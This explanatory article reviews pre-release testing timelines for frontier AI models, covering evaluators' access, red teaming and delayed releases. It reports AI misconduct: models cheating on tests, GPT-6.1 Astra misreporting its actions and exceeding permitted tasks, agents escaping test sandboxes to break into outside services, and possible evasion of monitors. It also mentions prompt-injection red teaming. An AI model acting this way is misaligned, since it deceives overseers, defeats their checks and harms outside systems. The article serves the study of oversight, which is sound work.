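# How long frontier AI models are tested before release

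## The steps before a release, and how testing time is counted

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Google's Gemini. Developers do pre-deployment testing before they offer such a model to customers or the public, to check what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or cheating on a task.

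Outside organisations have taken part in pre-release testing since at least GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, mostly by agreement with the developer. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document of voluntary steps that include working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). People openly disagree about how much time these outsiders need and how much they get, partly over the facts and partly because they count different things under the same word.

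### From checkpoint to launch

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An early checkpoint may lack some of the final model's skills or some of its training to refuse harmful requests. Testers often start with an early checkpoint because the final version may not exist until shortly before release.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, describes two stages of assessment. In the first, the developer's staff test whether the model crosses a threshold the company has tied to severe harm, such as substantial help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, and in the second stage its staff assess whether those safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

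OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows both stages. To measure biological ability, OpenAI asked the model questions about five steps in making a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of an agent. It also used 350 virology problems about troubleshooting experiments, and 108 questions that required correcting serious errors in laboratory protocols based on published ones. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took the protocol test for comparison. Every model scored below their median of 42%, but every model beat the median expert on the virology problems. Mixed results like these don't settle by themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as though it could.

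Some tests run for a fixed time that extra staff cannot shorten, though they can start many runs at once. In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the model works on each problem for 24 hours, and in some experiments for up to 100 hours.

A low score can mean that the model lacks a skill or that the tester failed to bring it out. Testers try to bring out skills with better prompts, tools, more computing power or further training, which is called elicitation. For this purpose, OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 that does not refuse requests, but it still calls its results a lower bound on what the model might do. The main concern is a false negative, a result that misses a dangerous ability or behaviour the model has.

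The decision to treat GPT-5 as dangerous in biology triggered the second stage. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and had added two automated monitors. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second model then judges whether the answer may reach the user. Testers check whether such safeguards work by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or to get past its safeguards. OpenAI ran its red-teaming campaigns on an internal platform, through the interface it sells to programmers, and in ChatGPT. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to plan violent attacks with GPT-5's reasoning model and the older o3 side by side, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5 safer in 65% of comparisons.

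Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers test a model, fix problems and test again until they decide to release it. Before GPT-5 launched, for example, two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email. They used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads, and reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI changed some safeguards before the launch and left other work for afterwards, so a late finding does not necessarily delay a release.

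The developer decides internally whether to release a model. For GPT-5, OpenAI prepared an internal report on its biological safeguards, and its safety advisory group concluded from the report that the safeguards reduced the risks far enough under the company's own framework. The public gets the system card, a document that the developer publishes with a model to report its tests, results and safeguards. OpenAI published the GPT-5 card on launch day, 7 August 2025, and added a section of tests on the model's reasoning on 24 April 2026. A test that appears in a system card may therefore have taken place well after the release.

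A model can have more than one release date. In a staged release, a small group of users gets the model first and a larger group gets it later, so the time a tester has before release depends on which group's date is used. The developer's employees also often use a model for their own work before any customer does, which is called internal deployment.

### Who tests, and what each group can see

The developer's own staff have the most access to a model, though they work for the company that wants to release it. They have every checkpoint, the training records and the logs of internal use, and they can start testing during training.

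Private evaluators are organisations outside both government and the developer. METR, a research nonprofit, studies whether models could cause a catastrophe by acting autonomously; Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming; SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology that could help an attacker. They usually reach the model through an API, which sends their requests to computers the developer controls, and they see what the developer agrees to show them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. OpenAI also provided the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before an answer), a setup guide for its coding tool, answers to a questionnaire, and information about incidents during internal use. Apollo Research had less access to GPT-5, with OpenAI limiting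 how fast it could draw on the model's internal reasoning.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR must also take some information on trust. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, lists statements from OpenAI that its conclusions depend on but that METR has not verified, including that no training had directly pushed the model to hide its reasoning.

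Government institutes are state bodies that test models, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Frontier Model Forum considers outside help particularly valuable on highly specialised or classified subjects, where the developer may lack the data or expertise. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI access to several versions of the classifiers that screen for harmful content, along with details such as their architecture, known vulnerabilities and the scores they produce.

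One document can cover tests by all three groups. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on cyber tests by the private firm Irregular, by CAISI and by UK AISI, in addition to the company's own tests. A single figure for how long the model was tested would hide any differences in how long each group spent testing it.

### Five answers to one question

Information on how long models are tested is hard to find. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) puts the timeline of an unreleased model's evaluation in the most restricted class of information, which only the researchers directly involved can see. Published figures usually come from a sentence in a system card or from an evaluator's report after the launch, and they do not all use the same start and end points.

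The longest figures for testing time start from when the developer began recruiting testers. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but it did not state how long any of them had access to the model. The testing itself could have been much shorter than seven months.

A better-defined measure is the access window, the calendar time from a tester's first access to any version of the model until the model's release. The working period counts only the days within that window when the tester ran and analysed tests. Some sources report calendar days and others business days, so their figures are easy to miscompare. For example, 20 business days is about 28 calendar days. SecureBio gave both figures for its time with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, "4 business days (6 calendar days)".

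The length of METR's testing of GPT-5 depends on which date ends the count. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists 10 July 2025 as the date METR received its first checkpoint, 1 August as the date it shared preliminary results, and 7 August as the date OpenAI released the model. By those dates, METR had the model for 22 days before sharing preliminary results and 28 days before the release. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen spot-checked it and advised readers to consult the original sources. OpenAI's system card includes no access dates, but OpenAI does state there that METR's work "spanned 3 weeks".

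| What one counts | Start and end | Result for METR and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since recruitment | No clear start | METR had already tested OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-4 |
| Access window | 10 July to 7 August | 28 days, or 20 business days |
| Working period | Within the window | Three weeks |
| Time with the released version | Start unclear | The system card does not identify the version |
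| Time between results and launch | 1 to 7 August | 6 days |

Four weeks and six days are both accurate counts of the testing time, so people can cite whichever supports their praise or criticism of the arrangement. The figure of three weeks also fits the dates well, since 22 days separate the first checkpoint from the preliminary results. METR used the model for at most 28 days, as it is unclear whether its access lasted until launch day.

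The six days also matter because they were the time in which OpenAI could have acted on METR's findings. The first of August was a Friday and the launch was on a Thursday, so there were three full working days in between, enough to read a report and postpone a launch but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again. METR's conclusions were reassuring, so the short interval made no difference in this case. But METR objected that even the first day of access came late for the risks it studies. A model that can sabotage research, or that thieves can steal, is already dangerous while the company uses it internally. According to the OpenAI card, if METR had found serious risks of this kind, the best time to deal with them would already have passed.

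The time spent testing the version actually released is the measure that outsiders can least often work out. GPT-5's system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for model families, while OpenAI's API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on gaps in developers' disclosures that uses GPT-5 as its worked example, points out that nobody outside can tell which dated version produced the published safety scores. The settings tested can also differ from those released. OpenAI ran its tests of dangerous capabilities at a higher verbosity than customers could select, and it did not repeat its safety tests on the "pro" setting, saying that results for the ordinary setting were a strong proxy.

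Outside testers have had this problem from the start. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that when ARC, the organisation METR grew out of, examined GPT-4, a reliable judgment would have needed further experiments on the final version and fine-tuning (additional training on chosen examples) by ARC itself. A developer can lengthen the access window by handing over a checkpoint sooner, but the model then has more time to change before launch, so testers may spend the extra days on a version that customers never use.

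Two organisations can report different lengths for the same work. OpenAI said METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, took 15 days, while METR said it took three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI meant working days, but it did not specify. Testing time can also be counted in hours of labour. OpenAI reports that over 400 outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours red teaming GPT-5. That averages about twelve and a half hours per person, but the total doesn't show how many days the testers had or how long any one of them could pursue a promising line of attack.

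### What a day of access is worth

Charnock and colleagues separate three dimensions of access: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

The paper's scale for access to the model itself has three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access shows the tester some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next piece of text, and lets the tester fine-tune the model on examples of their choosing. White-box access also lets the tester see all of the model's internal calculations and retrain it towards any objective. According to the paper, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model as of January 2026.

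The information a developer gives evaluators covers the training data, the configuration in which it will deploy the model, its own test results, and its safeguards. This can range from a yes-or-no assurance to full internal reports and transcripts. Evaluators who know what the developer has already tried can use their limited time to test other things.

The paper treats one to three weeks of testing as short. In that time evaluators can run existing tests and catch obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. METR had three weeks to test GPT-5, the top of that range. This is much longer than many outside evaluators have had, but a little less than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most tests.

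A rate limit shows how these dimensions interact. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, and that runs are independent of each other. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 runs. A tester whom the developer limits to 100 runs a day needs 30 days to do that many, while a tester with 3,000 runs a day needs one day. If the first tester has only two weeks, the chance of seeing the behaviour is about 75%, even though a table of durations would list that test as fourteen times as long as the second tester's one-day test.

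Refusals also make tests less informative, and more testing time does not fix this. If testers have only the version with safety training, they can't tell whether a model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure is able to explain it. Google DeepMind says outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024, which was long by the standards of the field. But according to the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, the company shared only a version with safety training and did not allow evaluators to fine-tune it. Those testers could still have missed an ability that a little fine-tuning would have uncovered.

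Two evaluations of equal length can differ a good deal in how meaningful they are. METR describes its work on o3 and its work on GPT-5 as three weeks each, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, considered the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than those of past models. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, she credited both increased access and better evaluation science, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. METR's access included the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), automated review of that reasoning turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

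Charnock and colleagues say that a company unable to give evaluators more days can partly make up for it with deeper access. Access to the model's probabilities, for instance, lets evaluators reach a statistically sound result from fewer samples. But they also argue that the dimensions are not true substitutes for one another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves, may be very hard to find from outside however much the tester knows about the training data. Deeper access also usually takes more time to use, and a tester with only three days would get little from a large set of internal documents.

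The time an evaluator needs depends heavily on whether the tests already exist. An evaluator with a finished set of tasks can learn a lot in one week with an unrestricted model and no cap on runs, and would probably learn less in a month with a filtered and rate-limited one. An evaluator who has to build a new test needs weeks with either kind of access. METR had a mild version of this problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's own agent software would bring out more ability than METR's, but for infrastructure reasons it could not run a fully like-for-like comparison before the assessment ended.

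Some questions can't be answered through an API, however many days testers have. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, but was somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly. A later model might seem to cheat less because it has learned to evade the monitors. METR considers it impossible to rule that out in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems.

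## Testing inside the companies, from GPT-4 to 2026

The developer's own staff can see those internal systems, but they too may have little time to test them. The best-known complaint about this uses GPT-4 as the point of comparison. OpenAI has said in several places that it spent six months making GPT-4 safe before release. Some journalists have reported this as six months of testing, but the work OpenAI describes includes much more than testing.

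### GPT-4's six months

OpenAI wrote in its launch post of 14 March 2023 that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, using lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2023). Aligning a model means training it to behave as its developer intends, so this mostly describes training. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, similarly described about six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use (Fortune, 2023). Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had spent over six months making the model "safer and more aligned". It also wrote that it had waited over six months to understand the model's capabilities, benefits and risks, which sounds more like testing.

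OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports six months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launch. Only the risk assessment is clearly testing, and the company doesn't say how much of the time it took. OpenAI says it took the six months partly because it feared that launching GPT-4 would push its rivals to hurry and lower their safety standards. Forecasters it recruited predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce this danger. Part of the wait may therefore have had little to do with how long the tests took.

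OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month. More than 50 took part. They tested early versions of the model first, then versions with safeguards still in development. When they found a problem, OpenAI's staff changed the training or added a classifier, then ran another round of tests. The staff also built automated tests that prompted successive checkpoints for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, with classifiers and people sorting the answers. Because testing and training alternated, nobody can work out from the dates how many months OpenAI spent on testing.

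Some of the experts' work was slow because it involved steps that more computing power could not speed up, such as waiting for a delivery. One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, altering molecules and checking what suppliers sell, and had it look for purchasable compounds similar to a leukaemia drug. The drug was harmless, but the same steps could be used to find substitutes for a dangerous compound. GPT-4 found some candidates, and the tester tried to order one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the compound was delivered to the tester's home.

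The version that customers received was tested for much less time. OpenAI dates its internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March 2023, four days before the release, though staff had already tested several similar versions. OpenAI acknowledges that the final version, which ARC never had, could take in more text at once and solve problems better, and that both improvements were relevant to the abilities ARC was looking for. GPT-4 is therefore good evidence that OpenAI once left about seven months between the end of training and the launch, but not that anyone tested the finished product for long.

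### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's staff tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week before its launch on 13 May 2024, according to a July 2024 Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal. Three anonymous people familiar with the work said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had already chosen a launch date. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new framework for catastrophic risks. Staff expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated the framework as an afterthought.

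OpenAI disputed the criticism but not the length of the testing. A member of its preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, told the newspaper that one week had been enough to complete them. He admitted the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company had not cut corners and would allow more time in future.

The one-week figure leaves out a lot of preparation. The team had started dry runs a few weeks earlier and had lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

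This was a sensible precaution, because the company would not have had to choose between a dangerous launch and a missed date if the results were bad. But it could work only if the testers noticed a problem within the week and someone had time to consider it. The team had warned the company's Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published almost three months after the launch, describes a much longer testing period. More than 100 outside red teamers had access to successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, from about ten weeks before the launch to six weeks after it. Ten people tested early checkpoints, and 30 then tested checkpoints with the first safeguards. The last two phases had 65 people each, and in the final one they talked to the model through the iPhone app, as a customer would.

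The ten weeks were spent on red teaming, which concentrated on the model's new ability to hold a spoken conversation, while the one week was spent on tests for catastrophic risks, most of which covered text and images. OpenAI held back some multimedia features at the 13 May launch, so some of the later red teaming still took place before the feature it examined was released.

The longer process also gave OpenAI time to change the model. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice, so OpenAI restricted it to preset voices and built a classifier that cuts off any other. Between an early version and the deployed one, the rate at which the model correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice rose from 83% to 98%. Its accuracy on questions about sensitive traits, such as a speaker's accent, rose from 60% to 84%. Improvements like these need several rounds of testing and retraining.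 With only a week before a fixed launch date, the company can do little about a bad result except switch to another version or postpone.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Nine months after the Washington Post's story, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months. Eight people familiar with the testing told her that it had become less thorough, and that there was too little time and money for finding and reducing risks. The blogger Goldbach reproduces most of her article in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

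The article appeared shortly before the release of o3, a model for complex reasoning that OpenAI hoped to launch the following week. Some of o3's testers had less than a week for safety checks. One tester called the haste "reckless" and said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. People familiar with the matter blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. They also said GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of those testers said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

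OpenAI replied that testing took less time because the company had made it more efficient, partly by automating it. It said that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Both sides agreed that the time had fallen but disagreed about whether the testing had got worse.

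How far testing time had fallen is much less certain. The sources said GPT-4's testers had six months, but OpenAI gives the same figure for all its safety work on that model, including the training. Some individual testers had less than a week with o3, while METR had three weeks. "From months to days" may therefore compare the longest possible figure for GPT-4 with the shortest for o3, in which case the fall for a typical tester was smaller. The sources were also anonymous. Other outlets soon repeated the claim. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relied on the Financial Times's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

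OpenAI had committed to building customised versions of its models to test how much harm they could do in the wrong hands. For example, it would fine-tune a model on specialised virology material, then check whether the model could help someone make a virus more transmissible. The Financial Times article also complained that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model, and had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after such training. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini includes a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o, on one biological task. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that companies that skip these tests could be underestimating the worst risks of their models.

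OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning tests, that its methods were the best it could manage, and that it described them openly in its reports. The lack of an agreed recipe doesn't explain why a company would fine-tune an old model when it has a stronger one. Cost is a likelier explanation, since people familiar with such tests said they require outside experts, new datasets, engineers' time and a lot of computing. The "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 that OpenAI tested a few months later only partly met the complaint. Training a model to stop refusing reveals what it already knows about viruses, but the customised versions were supposed to show what it could do after someone had taught it more.

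The article's last criticism was that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints and then kept improving the model before release. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. That may well have been true, but outsiders couldn't check, and the final version of GPT-4 had been noticeably more capable than the ones ARC tested. OpenAI's reply also fits poorly with its claim that automation has made its tests quick. If it has, the company could easily repeat them on the final version, and nobody would have to take its word that the two were the same.

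### What automation can and can't shorten

Automation saves a lot of time on some steps. Mint reported that in October 2024, when Anthropic was about to release an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Newton Cheng, who ran cybersecurity testing there, launched a thousand copies of an AI program at once, each with instructions to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data. Within minutes, one copy reported that it had succeeded. If each attempt took a day, running all thousand one after another would take almost three years. Anthropic's 11-person testing team ran thousands of tests that month.

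OpenAI saved time on GPT-4o by reusing old tests. Its staff took questions they had written for text models, had a speech program read them aloud, and in most cases scored a transcript of the spoken answer. This gave them a large set of voice tests without recording anyone. OpenAI acknowledges that mathematics and code don't convert well to speech, that synthetic audio lacks the background noise and interruptions of a real call, and that a transcript doesn't show whether the model answered in the wrong voice.

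People still have to decide what to test. Anthropic's team spent months consulting outside experts and its own stress testers before running any tests, and Anjali Gopal, who led the biology tests, had to prepare questions about chemical and biological weapons. Afterwards the team had to judge whether the model was close to the company's next danger level and make a recommendation to Anthropic's leaders and board. A developer can therefore truthfully report a one-week test that took half a year to prepare. But all the preparation happens before anyone has seen the new model, so it is aimed at dangers the team already expects.

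People also have to interpret the results, and their company has a stake in the outcome. In October 2024, some of the protections that Anthropic required at the next danger level were not ready, so a high rating would have delayed the model. Logan Graham, who led the team, told Mint that he had never felt a conflict between the company's finances and its safety promises. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, was less confident about the industry as a whole. He said that without hard constraints, a company can easily talk itself into cutting the tests "a little bit short" to keep up with competitors. Automated tests don't remove this temptation, because someone at the company still decides what score is too high and whether to spend another week testing after a borderline result.

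By 2026 automated testing had itself become dangerous. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from isolated test environments and broken into outside services, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Australia's public health insurance system. In September another agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools. Such a pause also stops many of the most important tests, because testers can hardly find out what an agent will do without giving it tools. The time before release keeps growing during the pause, but testers learn little about the model.

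### Releases that companies held back in 2026

The clearest case of a company stopping a release because of its own tests is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release the model, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking with the user, and in some cases turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

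GPT-6.1 Astra had these faults, but it was better at finishing tasks. OpenAI had been trying to cure its models of what it calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished. A model that tries harder to finish a task is also more likely to exceed what the user allowed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was difficult to find the right balance and that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision therefore depended on how much misbehaviour OpenAI would accept in return for more finished work, and a company under greater pressure to launch might have decided differently.

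The model's dishonesty also makes testing harder. Automated tests take little effort partly because software can read through thousands of results. But a model that misreports its actions can pass a test that relies on its own report. Testers then need to compare the report with independent logs of every action, which takes more work.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, says OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, while Engadget says the model was scrapped. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, after looking for the cause of the problems and using further training to reward the right behaviour. Customers will then get a different model, and the test results that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra can't show that its successor is safe. Jain described the results but not how many days the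 tests took, so the case shows that internal testing can stop a launch, but not how long that testing takes.

Anthropic also held models back, though the delays are less clearly tied to particular test results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had held back Mythos, one of its most capable models, from February to June 2026. He thought this had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. The four-month delay was long by the industry's standards, but the company could have spent that time on safeguards rather than tests.

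On 30 November Amodei announced two further measures in a new essay. One was a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the pause was meant to let safety and security work catch up. Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause, covering some newer models and lasting until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. Anthropic had released updated versions of Mythos and Fable, its other top model, only three weeks earlier, on 9 November.

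The other measure, which attracted more headlines, was Anthropic's postponement of the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of making a model, from November to January. Amodei said that he might postpone it again. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presents this as a delay to a model, but before pre-training there is no model to test. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei also said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The postponement is therefore not a case, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, of test results changing a company's plans.

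It may still affect how well Anthropic tests the next model. The company is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Before it uses major changes to its algorithms in training, it will also assess whether they are safe and whether staff can still monitor the resulting model. Staff could then catch some problems before the crowded weeks leading up to a launch. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If he is right, a company that waited as long between training and release as OpenAI did with GPT-4 would now lose its entire lead.

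The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. However, Anthropic had told investors in a stock-market filing of 26 October that it had recently delayed pre-training of a new model by more than a month. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that some part of the schedule did change.

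In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have the same kind of access as employees. This may provide a better check on testing, because the evaluators could see when staff received a model, how many days they spent testing it, and whether anyone asked for more time.

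## Time given to private evaluators

The developer decides how long external evaluators can test an unreleased model. Most published access periods are between one and three weeks. METR reports that it had four weeks with GPT-5, the longest period with known dates. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, which is among the shortest.

These figures vary widely in quality. The best source is a dated log that METR published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio gives the first and last days of its access to GPT-5.5, and METR states that it received GPT-4.5 a week before the release. Several other figures come from the AI-compiled list by miclchen: METR's dates for o1-preview and o1-mini, its single week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Apollo Research's dates for Claude Opus 4.6, and the time outside groups had with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The list quotes a system card or an evaluator's report for each,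 so readers can check them.

The list may not be typical, because it leaves out models whose outside testers didn't publish how long their testing lasted. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a summary of a longer document, mentions several checkpoints but no access dates. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, *METR*, a page in an unofficial digest of the system card, describes a test on an unpublished machine-learning project. The model rediscovered four of the project's five key insights, work that might have taken an experienced engineer up to a week. The page doesn't give the length of METR's own testing.

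In the table, a dash means that the source in the last column gives no answer.

| Model and release | Evaluator | First access | Time given or spent | Version tested | Evaluator's comment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | — | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 checkpoint | — | miclchen |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August | 12 days | — | No confident upper limit on ability | miclchen; METR |
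| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 September | 6 days | — | No confident upper limit on ability | miclchen; METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | A week before release | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | — | METR; miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | — | Most work done in one week | — | — | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | — | 15 days (OpenAI); three weeks (METR) | Earlier checkpoints | "Only three weeks" | OpenAI; miclchen |
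| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July | Three weeks | — | — | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | — | Less than a week | — | — | Charnock and colleagues; miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 4 November | Two weeks | Early and final checkpoints | One comparison left incomplete | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 24 January | — | Two checkpoints | New experiments would take too long; no formal assessment | miclchen |
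| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | No systematic test of jailbreaks | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | METR | — | — | Pre-release snapshot | — | *METR* web page |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (limited release) | METR | — | — | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Measurement not robust | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (limited release) | SecureBio | — | — | Several checkpoints, one "railfree" | — | SecureBio |
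| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | — | 4 business days (6 calendar days) | — | Reduced its scope | NPR |

Gemini 4, Muse Spark, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 are not in the table, but outsiders may have tested them, and someone may have published a figure. METR lists 12 evaluation reports that it produced in partnership with developers, the latest on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The table has a duration for six of them.

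A reported testing period may also include work done after the launch. METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is dated 4 April 2025, at least five weeks after the model's release, so some of the work may have been done after the release. Some outside results come out only once customers have the model. On 1 September, for example, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) announced an independent analysis by LatchBio of Grok 4.6, which had been released in August.

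### How much of the window goes to the final model

METR had two weeks of access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but much less time to collect the results it published. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. The next day, METR sent OpenAI questions about the model's training and abilities and gained access to a copy that displayed its reasoning. A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and OpenAI answered the most important questions on 10 November.

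METR learned on 11 November that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI announced the launch on 19 November in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025).

Except where METR clearly refers to an early checkpoint, the results in its report date from after the bug notice. METR therefore had two days to collect new results before its preliminary report, and a week to collect them before the launch. "Two weeks" is a fair description of the evaluation's length, but gives little indication of how long METR spent on the runs behind its main conclusion.

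METR could do a lot of work in two days because it already had its tasks and software. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates this by having the model attempt 170 software tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. An automated monitor checked 385 of the runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of those by hand.

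METR's staff also read many of the early checkpoint's failed runs to see whether the model or the task was at fault, and identified seven problematic tasks. Leaving those out raised the estimate for the final model to 3 hours 28 minutes, which didn't change METR's conclusion. METR used the early checkpoint for three of its five attempts at each of two long programming projects, and all ten attempts failed. Work on an early checkpoint can therefore tell evaluators something about the final model if the two are similar, which evaluators have to judge from a few days of testing and what the developer tells them.

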